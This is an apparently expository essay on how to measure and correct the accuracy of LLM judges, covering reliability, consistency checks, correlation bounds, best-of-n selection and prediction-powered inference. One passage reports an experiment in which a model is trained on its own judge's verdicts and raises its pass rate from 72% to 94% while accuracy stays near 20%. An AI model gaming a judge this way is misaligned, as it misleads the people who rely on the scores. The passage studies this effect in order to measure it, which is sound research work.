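Averaging over runs, prompts and models makes a judge's scores more consistent and often raises their correlation with a reference-based judge's scores. Neither result shows that the scores are correct, because a judge can repeat its mistakes and the reference-based judge can make the same ones.

### From consistent scores to correct ones

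Poor reliability limits validity. By the attenuation formula, scores with a reliability of 0.5 can't correlate above √0.5, or about 0.71, with anything, including the truth. But good reliability doesn't guarantee any validity.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes had 21 judges from nine providers compare pairs of answers from MT-Bench, RewardBench and JudgeBench. JudgeBench's 350 items are labelled for correctness rather than preference. The judges gave about 541,000 verdicts, all at temperature zero. Sixteen of them also compared the same pairs three to five times in both orders. These comparisons measured test–retest reliability (how well repeated verdicts agree) and position bias (how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50%).

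| Judge | Test–retest reliability | Position bias | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 0.841 |

The three judges are almost equally consistent but differ widely in how often they are right. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent of the sixteen, yet it favoured one position in 69% of its verdicts. Its kappa on JudgeBench was the third lowest of all 21 judges.

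The test–retest figures are high partly because the judges were run at temperature 0. Reruns at temperature 1 would at least have shown which verdicts were close. Only Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash combined a reliability above 0.95 with a position bias above 0.10, so most consistent judges probably have less position bias than these two. But an evaluator who knows only that a judge is consistent can't tell whether its position bias is high.

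Raw agreement with people can also be misleading. On MT-Bench it was 79% to 85%, while kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. With three possible verdicts and a chance rate of one-third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Ties may explain some of the rest, because the raw figures leave out pairs that people called ties and kappa probably includes them.

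Agreement among several judges is no more reliable a sign of correctness. Kohli's nine judges were either all right or all wrong on 341 items, and they were all wrong on 15% of those.

### Whether low reliability disqualifies a judge

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use reliability as an entry requirement. Seven judges rated texts and images with an original prompt and three slightly altered versions, which had typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. The method assumes that every item has a hidden quality θ, and that the probability of a score of at least k with prompt p is

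1 / (1 + e^(−α_p(θ − β_pk))),

where β_pk is the quality at which that probability reaches one half, and α_p is how sharply the prompt separates good items from bad ones. Marginal reliability is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty of the estimates. Choi and colleagues accept values above 0.7, following a convention in psychology, and write that a low value suggests a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

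They don't treat high marginal reliability as proof of validity, and a judge that passes still has to be compared with people. In their own image tests, marginal reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but the correlation with human ratings was close to zero.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu argues that a low value doesn't show that a judge is unfit either. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten statements. Each answer included a random selection of the statements, often with similar-sounding sentences replacing the others, so the correct verdict on each statement was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decided which statements each answer made. On the 180 answers for which it produced usable output, 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong.

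Zhu computed the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, which measures whether answers that satisfy one line of a checklist also tend to satisfy the others. It was 0.5223 for Claude's verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free ones. The coefficient is low even for error-free verdicts because the answers contained the checklist's statements almost at random. The average correlation between two lines was only 0.098, and for ten lines the Spearman–Brown formula gives 10 × 0.098/(1 + 9 × 0.098) = 0.52.

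The values are nearly identical partly by coincidence. If Claude had made errors independently at the same rates, the coefficient would have fallen to 0.47, but its errors clustered in certain answers, which raised the coefficient again. Zhu's simulations are stronger evidence. They varied the judge's error rate and the spread in answer quality, which ranged from 0 (no systematic difference) to 0.8 (nearly the full range of scores).

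| Spread of quality | No errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

With the same error rate of 4.72%, the coefficient can range from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on the set of answers. Range restriction causes this, and it affects correlations too. A judge with a 20% error rate on a varied set looks about as reliable as one with a 10% error rate on a narrower set.

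Zhu's coefficient compares checklist lines, while Choi and colleagues compare wordings of a prompt, so the experiment doesn't test their method directly. But their measure also depends on how much the items differ in quality, and this seems to have affected their results. All seven judges fell below 0.7 when rating whether chat replies were understandable, with values between 0.34 and 0.53. Most of the replies were probably understandable, which seems a likelier explanation than a defect in every judge. The rating scale also matters, since GPT-4o's marginal reliability for judging how natural a reply sounds was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale.

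A fixed threshold of 0.7 is therefore hard to justify. Comparing judges on the same answers and scale is fairer, though a judge whose errors cluster can still look better than it is.

### What evaluators can learn without references

Repeating or rewording a prompt shows how much the scores depend on chance or phrasing. Contradictions also prove that some verdicts are wrong. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of the three must be wrong, whatever the right order is.

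*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a test for 13 judges. Each judge compared six answers to each of 650 questions, seeing every pair in both orders, and so gave 30 verdicts per question. A program then found the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. The judge made at least that many errors.

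Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent judge. Removing its contradictions meant changing an average of 1.1 verdicts when the answers came from models of very different ability, and 4.1 when one model had written all six. At least 4% of its verdicts were therefore wrong in the easier case, and at least 14% in the harder one. At least 3.75 of the 4.1 changes were needed because the judge changed its preference when the two answers swapped places, so an evaluator with a small budget could only swap the order and skip the search for circular preferences.

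The lower bound also seems to track real errors. Across the 13 judges, its rank correlation with error rates measured against labels was 0.79 on one benchmark and 0.88 on another. But the judges ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these correlations are weak evidence that the bound can distinguish between two strong judges. A steady bias, such as a preference for longer answers, also produces no contradictions.

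Disagreements between judges also set limits on their accuracy. If two judges give different pass-or-fail verdicts on 30 of 100 answers, one of them is wrong each time, so at least one judge has made 15 or more errors. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) generalizes this by working out every set of results that is logically consistent with the judges' verdicts, including those where the judges make the same mistakes. But if two judges agree on everything, they could both be entirely right or entirely wrong.

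In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) combined several such checks to choose judges for a model that coaches dental hygiene students. They looked for missing or constant scores, compared three local judges with two commercial ones, tested whether judges favoured models from their own family, and checked whether the choice of coach depended on the judge. The checks uncovered coaching replies that had been cut off and one commercial judge that reported hallucinations no other judge reported. On six of seven measures, two local judges agreed with the commercial judges about as well as the commercial judges agreed with each other. But no dental hygienist had graded the replies, and DeShong and colleagues say these checks can't establish accuracy.

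Consistency checks also don't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. Zhu's labels showed that Claude accepted 10.4% of the missing statements but rejected only 0.1% of those present. It gave one answer about refrigerators credit for an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned. Five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of the 85 errors, and a team with labels would know which lines to rewrite.

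### How much a correlation with the yardstick guarantees

Evaluators who correlate F with B hope that if F correlates with B, and B with the true quality T, then F also correlates with T. Let a be the correlation of F with B, and b that of B with T. Then

r_FT ≥ ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

Cook (2019) explains this geometrically in *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive*. If we subtract the average from each set of scores and rescale the result to length one, we can draw each set as an arrow. The correlation between two sets is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The angle between F and T can't be larger than the angle between F and B plus the angle between B and T. If both correlations with B are 0.8, each angle is 36.9 degrees, so F and T are at most 73.7 degrees apart and their correlation is at least 0.28. If both are 0.7, the maximum angle is 91.1 degrees, and the correlation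 between F and T could be slightly negative.

| F with B (a) | B with T (b) | Lowest F with T | ab | Highest F with T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

The exact value is

r_FT = ab + p√((1 − a²)(1 − b²)),

where p is the partial correlation of F and T given B. To get it, we subtract from F and T whatever a straight line can predict from B, then correlate what is left. If F differs from B mostly where B is wrong, for instance because a reference is incomplete, p is positive and F is better than ab suggests. If F adds errors of its own that are unrelated to T, p is zero. The lowest value requires p to be −1, which is rare, but p can easily be negative.

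The last row of the table shows how much it helps for B to be accurate. When B is almost always right, as on the solar-cell questions, the correlation of F with B is nearly a direct test of F. When b is around 0.8, F's correlation with correctness can vary widely even if F correlates highly with B. If B had a correlation of exactly 0.80 with human scores, the minimum that *Judge's Verdict* requires, and F had a correlation of 0.80 with B, F's correlation with the human scores could be as low as 0.28.

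The bound also assumes that a and b come from the same answers. An evaluator can't take b from another study, because b would change with the spread and difficulty of the answers. They therefore need T for some of the answers to use the bound, and could then correlate F with T directly.

*when is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that correlation carries over on average if the variables are "generic". But F and B usually come from the same model and instructions, apart from the reference, so they are likely to share errors.

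### Shared causes

Suppose length and quality are uncorrelated, and each has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Let B be 0.8 times quality plus 0.6 times length, and F be 0.28 times quality plus 0.96 times length. F and B then correlate at 0.8 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.80, and B correlates with quality at 0.80, but F correlates with quality at only 0.28, the lowest value the bound allows. A judge that measured quality perfectly would also correlate with B at 0.80, so we can't use this correlation alone to distinguish a perfect judge from one that mostly rewards length.

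False beliefs can have the same effect when F and B come from one model and either B ignores the reference or the reference doesn't settle the question.

Even good judges can give wrong results when they are asked the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study of language models working in a team. The study was meant to count false statements that models asserted, but the judge looked for any statement that contradicted the facts, so it also counted models' reports of their teammates' errors. Three capable judges reproduced the mistake when their labels were scored in the same way. The mistake was more frequent in some team setups than in others, which biased the comparison between them. Adding a reference wouldn't necessarily help, because a reference shows which statements are false but not whether the model was asserting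 them.

### Testing for shared causes

The simplest check for length is to correlate each judge's scores with it. In the example above, F's correlation with length is 0.96, which would be an obvious warning. An evaluator can also ask how well F and B agree on answers of the same length, using the partial correlation

(r_FB − r_FL × r_BL) / √((1 − r_FL²)(1 − r_BL²)),

where L is length. If F and B correlate at 0.80, and their correlations with length are 0.8 and 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.24/√(0.36 × 0.51), or 0.56. So a good part of the agreement would come from length. But a high partial correlation isn't enough to clear a judge. In the invented example it is exactly 1, because quality is all that remains in either judge's scores once length is removed, even though quality contributes only 8% of F's variance. Controlling for length can also hide real agreement if the longer answers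 are in fact better.

Evidence on how much length matters to current judges is mixed. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that simple models using only surface features reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. In RewardBench, choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time, because an attempt to remove the advantage of long answers had overcorrected. So a judge can agree with such labels fairly often by relying on surface features alone, and checking only length may miss other features of style.

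An evaluator can test for shared beliefs by taking F and B from different models. If the correlation is much lower than with a single model, and the new B is as accurate as the old one, some of the earlier agreement probably came from using the same model for both. A correlation that stays high is only moderately reassuring, because models from different companies also share many errors.

Planting known errors gives more direct evidence. In the lease question, we could take the experts' correct working, change nine months to eight, adjust the result to $7,000, and see whether F's score falls. We would know that the altered answer is wrong, and no expert would have to write anything new.

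Chen and colleagues did this with scientific claims. Some of their edits changed only the wording or layout. Others were meant to make a claim go beyond its evidence, and human annotators decided which ones did. For example, "may improve performance in this basin" could become "may improve performance in all basins", which widens the claim, or "substantially and consistently improves performance", which states it more strongly. The researchers recorded how often a judge kept its verdict after a harmless edit (invariance) and how often it changed its verdict after a harmful one (sensitivity). Both measures are necessary because a judge that always gives the same verdict has perfect invariance and no sensitivity.

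Seven judges gave graded scores, which the researchers converted into verdicts using cut-offs chosen to keep invariance at 0.90 or above. Invariance averaged 0.945, but sensitivity averaged only 0.319, so the judges missed about two-thirds of the harmful edits. All seven noticed wider claims more often than stronger ones, by 12 percentage points on average. Overstatement is a subtle fault, and judges might catch a larger share of arithmetic errors. Planted errors should therefore resemble the mistakes that models really make, or the test will be too easy or too hard.

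### From questions with references to questions without

Questions with references are probably easier for judges than questions without them. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of answers to questions it can solve itself and on 55% of answers to questions it can't. Suppose also that it can solve 90% of the questions with references but only 40% of those without.

| | With references | Without references |
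|---|---|---|
| Questions the judge can solve | 90% | 40% |
| Verdicts that are right | 86.5% | 69% |
| Correlation with correctness | 0.73 | 0.38 |

The accuracy figures are weighted averages: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 55% = 86.5%, and 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 55% = 69%. The correlations assume that half the answers are correct and that the judge makes both kinds of error equally often, so the correlation equals 2 × accuracy − 1. The judge is the same in both columns, so neither a larger sample of questions with references nor more runs would have revealed the drop. The invented 55% is not especially pessimistic, given how little Krumdick and colleagues' judges agreed with experts on questions the judges couldn't answer.

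Norman and colleagues found that changing the questions affected judges unevenly. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, and the share of its verdicts that changed with the order of the answers rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were less sensitive to order on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Some of the change in rank may come from the labels rather than from difficulty, because MT-Bench records preferences and JudgeBench records correctness.

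It's hard to correct for this by asking people which questions are difficult. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared human ratings of 1,600 news summaries with ratings from 17 small open models. They estimated each summary's quality from each group's ratings, after allowing for differences in severity, and used how far individual ratings departed from what these estimates predicted as a sign of how hard the summary was to judge. Between the three expert raters and the larger models, the rank correlation was 0.69 for quality but only 0.09 for difficulty. The models had particular trouble with factual consistency, so cases that people find easy could still be hard for a judge, and cases that people find hard could be easy for it.

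A judge's errors also change with the models it grades. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underestimated stronger models, whose correct answers they often marked wrong. A correction measured on older, weaker models could therefore have the wrong sign for newer, stronger ones.

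*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about judges that read records of an agent's actions. A judge's error rates can depend on the records, so an evaluator can't generally apply the rates measured for one agent to another. The paper recommends correcting scores only for kinds of cases that the labelled data covers, and otherwise reporting all the values that remain possible. In the example above, an evaluator who knew both accuracy rates but not how many of the new questions the judge could solve would have to report a range of 55% to 90% for accuracy. To narrow that range, someone has to check a random sample of the new answers.

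## Using reference-free scores to rank, select and revise

Evaluators use judges' scores to rank models, to pick the best of several answers, and to tell a model what to fix. An error that is harmless for one use can make the scores useless for another. Evaluators can also keep the reference-free scores and correct their average with a few references.

### Ranking models

A judge's mistakes on single answers partly cancel in a model's average score, but a tendency to overrate one model more than another doesn't. Suppose model A is right on 80% of questions and model B on 78%, and the judge overstates A's accuracy by 3 points and B's by 7. With 100 questions, chance could put either model first. With 100,000, the judge will almost certainly put B first, at 85% against 83%.

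Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, showed how easily this happens on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They replaced the answer key with one model's own answers, which is a pure case of re-solving. Llama 3 70B answers 79% of the questions correctly, but using its answers as the key greatly changed the ranking of the ten best models on a public leaderboard. GPT-4's key, which was 84% correct, also changed the order of Claude Sonnet and hypothetical versions of it with some mistakes corrected.

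Reference-free scores can even reverse the order of two models. For example, a judge might grade 100 yes-or-no questions against its own answers, 80 of which are correct. Models P and Q are both right on those 80. Of the other 20, P gets 10 right and Q gets 15. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same, so the judge gives P credit for the 10 questions that P and the judge both get wrong, and P scores 90. Q is the better model but scores 85, because it shares only 5 wrong answers with the judge. A perfect model would score 80.

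In the worst case, a judge whose verdicts are right 85% of the time can overstate or understate a model's accuracy by 15 points. An evaluator could then trust only differences of more than 30 points. The best models often differ by one or two points, so guaranteeing the right order would require a judge that is more than 99% accurate on every model.

Real judges do much better than the worst case when the models differ widely. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni et al., 2024) had 48 judges score 63 models' responses to 500 instructions without references, then compared the resulting rankings with one based on human votes. The best judge reached a Kendall's τ of 0.83, which means it ordered more than 90% of model pairs the same way people did. Even Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.78.

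The remaining errors were systematic. Most judges overrated a model called Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. People ranked GPT-4-0613 27th, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Adding more judges of this kind would therefore not have corrected either model's position. The human votes came from a different set of prompts, so some of these gaps may be due to the prompts rather than the judges.

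Gera and colleagues also found that judges whose bias varied more from model to model tended to rank the models worse (a correlation of −0.56). Judges that exaggerated the gap between strong and weak models tended to rank them better (0.55), so this exaggeration seems to do little harm here. Accuracy on single answers did not reliably predict which judges ranked models best.

### Picking the best of several answers

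Many systems generate several answers to a question and show the user the one with the highest score. A judge that overrates every answer to a question equally does no harm, because only the order of those answers matters. But suppose four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system picks at random and gets an average quality of 0.74.

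Landesberg measures success by recovery, the share of the possible improvement that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of the judge's pick − average quality) / (quality of the best answer − average quality).

On the 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, GPT-5's recovery was only 21%, despite its pooled correlation of 0.47. It chose the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. The smaller test with five judges shows that recovery mostly follows the within-question correlation:

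| Judge | Within-question r | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 19% |

Landesberg suggests that selection becomes worthwhile at a within-question r of about 0.4, where it should recover roughly half of the possible gain. Recalibrating the scores raised the judges' pooled correlations by about 23% on average but barely changed how much of the gain selection recovered, because a correction that preserves the order of the scores leaves nearly all the picks the same.

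When GPT-5 had only two answers to judge, direct comparison cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs. But direct comparison did worse than separate scores for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 in a stricter test that compared every pair among four answers. Answers from a single model may be even harder to tell apart. In a pilot with 24 prompts, recovery was only 2%, although the pooled correlation was 0.70.

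Choosing among more answers also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less accurate at picking a verified record of an agent's work from a group with four to seven flawed records than from a pair with one. Some of this drop comes from the larger number of comparisons. If its errors were independent, a judge that prefers the good record to each flawed one 90% of the time would prefer it to all five flawed records in a group only 59% of the time.

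### Why the winning score is too high

The answer with the highest score is often one that the judge overrated, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) calculates the size of this effect for systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version with the best test score. The same formula applies to a judge that scores K answers to one question, if the answers' qualities and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed.

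Let s be the standard deviation of the answers' true qualities and e the standard deviation of the judge's errors. On average, the winning score exceeds the average score by κ√(s² + e²), where κ is 1.03 for four answers and 1.77 for 16. Only a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of this lead comes from higher true quality. The table sets s to one point.

| Size of the judge's errors | Answers | Real gain | Overstatement |
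|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| e = 1 | 16 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| e = 2 | 4 | 0.46 | 1.84 |
| e = 2 | 16 | 0.79 | 3.17 |

With the less accurate judge, going from four answers to 16 raises quality by 0.33 points and overstatement by 1.33 points. Hu and Tang found similar overstatements in practice, although there the errors came from testing on too few questions. When systems chose their instructions using 16 test questions, the final score overstated accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points when they used 256.

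Selecting from more answers may bring almost no gain if the judge rates some wrong answers as highly as any correct one, even though the formula implies that more answers always help at least a little. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small Qwen model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then judge them itself. For a single program, the judge's pass rate was 20 points above the share that passed the unit tests. For the program the judge chose from the 16, the gap was 59 points, while the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. A larger Qwen judge reduced the gap to 38 points.

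Training a model on a judge's verdicts repeats this selection many times. In Zhou's main experiment, a model learned to write answers to school mathematics questions that it would accept when acting as the judge. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. A panel of three judges from different companies still passed 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by switching off written reasoning. With reasoning on, the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only 9 to 13 points, because a judge can't overstate accuracy by more than the share of answers that are wrong.

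On these questions, the judge passed 1.2% of the wrong answers when it had to write its own answer before using the one it was grading, compared with 71.9% when the prompt merely told it to recalculate. On the coding problems, the same step narrowed the larger judge's gap from 38 points to 23 but widened the small judge's from 59 to 64, because most of the small judge's own programs were wrong. As in Krumdick and colleagues' pairwise tests, a self-written reference helps only if the judge can solve the problem.

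### Revising on a judge's feedback

The model that wrote an answer can also use a judge's comments to revise it. The model then acts on false complaints as well as true ones, so it may introduce errors into correct work.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, which also tested reference summaries, measured this damage. In its instruction-following test, two models wrote 1,080 responses to requests with constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash commented on each response, the model that wrote it revised it once, and the program checked the constraints again. The paper repeated the experiment on factual questions and arithmetic problems. Some judges lacked the request, source text or arithmetic problem that the answer had to respect.

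| | Constraints met | Factual answers correct | Arithmetic correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Feedback without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Feedback with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Error report based on the correct result | 90% | 81% | 91% |

Models met far more constraints after a bare request to revise than after feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the constraints. The two led to about the same number of repairs (98 and 90), but the feedback caused the models to break 331 constraints, compared with 56 for the bare request. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and the models broke the other 146 while changing something else. About 1,400 of the 1,664 constraints were already met before revision, so there were many more to break than to fix.

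Further rounds of revision made the result worse. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 73%, then to 71% and 68%. Acting only on the judge's most serious criticism reduced the harm by about 60%.

This judge saw only the response, which is less than a reference-free judge normally sees. In a more realistic test, the judge also saw the user's request, but without the constraints, as if those were in a separate system prompt. The share of constraints met still fell by 8 points.

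On the constraints and the arithmetic, the judge with the material saw the task and the answer but no reference solution, so it was an ordinary reference-free judge. It did well on the constraints because the request contains the exact requirements for a good response. But its feedback was hardly better than simply asking the model to revise, which requires no judge. On the arithmetic problems, its feedback led the model to correct 23 wrong solutions and spoil 29 correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave better feedback in the same role, raising arithmetic accuracy by about 6 points, so the benefit depends heavily on the judge.

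A bare request to revise isn't always safe either. It led the model to spoil 69 of 265 correct arithmetic solutions, perhaps because the model had nothing to check its work against and treated the request as a sign of an error. A team that wants to use feedback should therefore compare it with a bare request. It should measure the results with a program or with references, because the judge that gave the feedback will score a revision higher for following its mistaken complaints.

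### Correcting an average with a few references

An evaluator who needs a model's average score can score every answer without references and a random subset both ways. The average difference on the subset then corrects the average for the whole set:

corrected average = average F on all answers + average of (B − F) on the subset.

Suppose the reference-free judge passes 78% of 5,000 answers. The evaluator picks 200 of them at random, gets reference answers for those questions, and has the judge grade the 200 again using the references.

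| | Passes with reference | Fails with reference |
|---|---|---|
| Passes without reference | 130 | 26 |
| Fails without reference | 2 | 42 |

The pass rate on the subset is 78% without references and 66% with them, so the average difference is −0.12 and the corrected average is 0.78 − 0.12 = 0.66. If the 200 questions had been easier than usual, both judges would have passed more answers, but the difference would probably have changed less. Anchoring used the same subtraction on the essay judges. The errors this left in individual marks mostly cancel in an average.

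The method is older than language models. Mani, Xu and colleagues (*No Free Lunch*, 2025) note that survey statisticians have long used the same estimators. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) brought the approach to language evaluation, but the automatic metrics of the time reduced the number of human ratings needed by only 3% to 14%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gave the method its current name.

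In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the simple subtraction with an older correction that estimates how often the judge passes correct answers and fails wrong ones, then solves for the true pass rate. Both methods give 0.66 in the example, but the researchers proved that the subtraction has a smaller error in large samples.

The corrected average is an unbiased estimate of the average score the reference-based judge would have given, however bad the reference-free judge is. It therefore keeps any errors caused by wrong references. The subset used for the correction must be a random sample of all the answers, not just of answers to questions that already have references.

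The judge's scores also need a separate correction for each model. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) corrected a cheap judge's scores using those from a judge that cost 16 times as much. A correction learned on one system worked for three similar ones, but the corrected scores overstated the quality of a deliberately unhelpful system by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Separate corrections needn't require more references, only more calls to the judge, because one reference can be used for every model's answer to the same question.

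Landesberg and Narayan ranked 99% of pairs of systems correctly with the more expensive judge scoring 5% of the answers. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they compared only five systems, one of them deliberately bad. The uncorrected scores were clearly unsafe, since their 95% confidence intervals never contained the true average in 50 trials.

### How many references a judge can save

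The subset doesn't have to get the full correction. A more general version multiplies the reference-free part by a weight λ:

average B on the subset + λ × (average F on all answers − average F on the subset).

With λ = 1 this is the subtraction above, and with λ = 0 it ignores the reference-free judge. Let n be the size of the subset, σ_B and σ_F the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, and r their correlation. If the unlabelled answers are so numerous that the average F on all answers is practically exact, the variance of the estimate is

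(σ_B² − 2λrσ_Bσ_F + λ²σ_F²)/n.

The variance is smallest when λ = rσ_B/σ_F, where it equals σ_B²(1 − r²)/n. References alone would give a variance of σ_B²/n, so n references now give the same precision as n/(1 − r²) references would alone.

| Correlation r | 100 references do the work of |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.8 | 278 |
| 0.9 | 526 |
| 0.95 | 1,026 |

In the example with 200 references, r is 0.69 and the best weight is 0.79. The margin of error is 6.6 points with the references alone, 4.9 with the plain subtraction and 4.8 with the best weight, which is about as precise as using 380 references alone. The r in this formula is the correlation across one model's answers to different questions. A judge that mainly recognises hard questions can therefore reduce the margin of error, even though it would not help in choosing between answers to the same question.

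The plain subtraction can do worse than ignoring the judge. If both sets of scores have the same spread, it helps only when their correlation, r, is above 0.5. In a deforestation example in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, using a weak prediction model raised the number of labels needed for a significant result from 35 to 40.

The best weight avoids this problem in theory, but the evaluator has to estimate it from the same small subset, which adds error. Mani and colleagues calculated that, for scores that follow a bell curve, the weighted method beats references alone only if r exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.35 for 10 references and 0.14 for 50. Most usable judges will meet that condition. But using the same references to choose the weight and to calculate the margin of error tends to make the margin too small.

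Averaging repeated scores raises r, so fewer references are needed for the same precision. In the earlier table, five runs raised r from 0.50 to 0.61 for a judge with a single-run reliability of 0.6. With five runs of this judge, 100 references would give as precise an estimate as 159 references without a judge, compared with 133 for a single run. Infinitely many runs would raise that number to about 173. For the judge with a reliability of 0.9, five runs would add the equivalent of only about four references.

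Dorner and colleagues proved that if a judge's verdicts on a model's answers are right no more often than the answers themselves, r² can't exceed 0.5, and the judge can at most double the value of the references. This limit matters for testing the best models. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and 90% of the judge's verdicts are right. At best, the judge fails every wrong answer and an equal number of correct ones. Only half of its fails are then right, r is 0.67, and 100 references with the judge are worth as much as 180 without it.

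The proof assumes that the true scores are pass or fail, that the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, that the evaluator chooses the subset uniformly at random, and that the estimate uses only the scores and not the questions. A similar limit holds for this kind of correction when the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts. The limit rises if the judge is more accurate than the model, and could reach a factor of four if the judge makes half as many mistakes. A judge can be that accurate when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a strong judge grades a weak model.

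Savings were often well below the limit. On MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found a factor above two for pass-or-fail verdicts only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit doesn't apply to the more recent solar-cell questions, because Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right verdict on 85% of answers while only a fifth of the answers were correct. But its reported error rates imply an r of about 0.56, so combining its verdicts with 100 references would still give an estimate only about as precise as 145 references alone.
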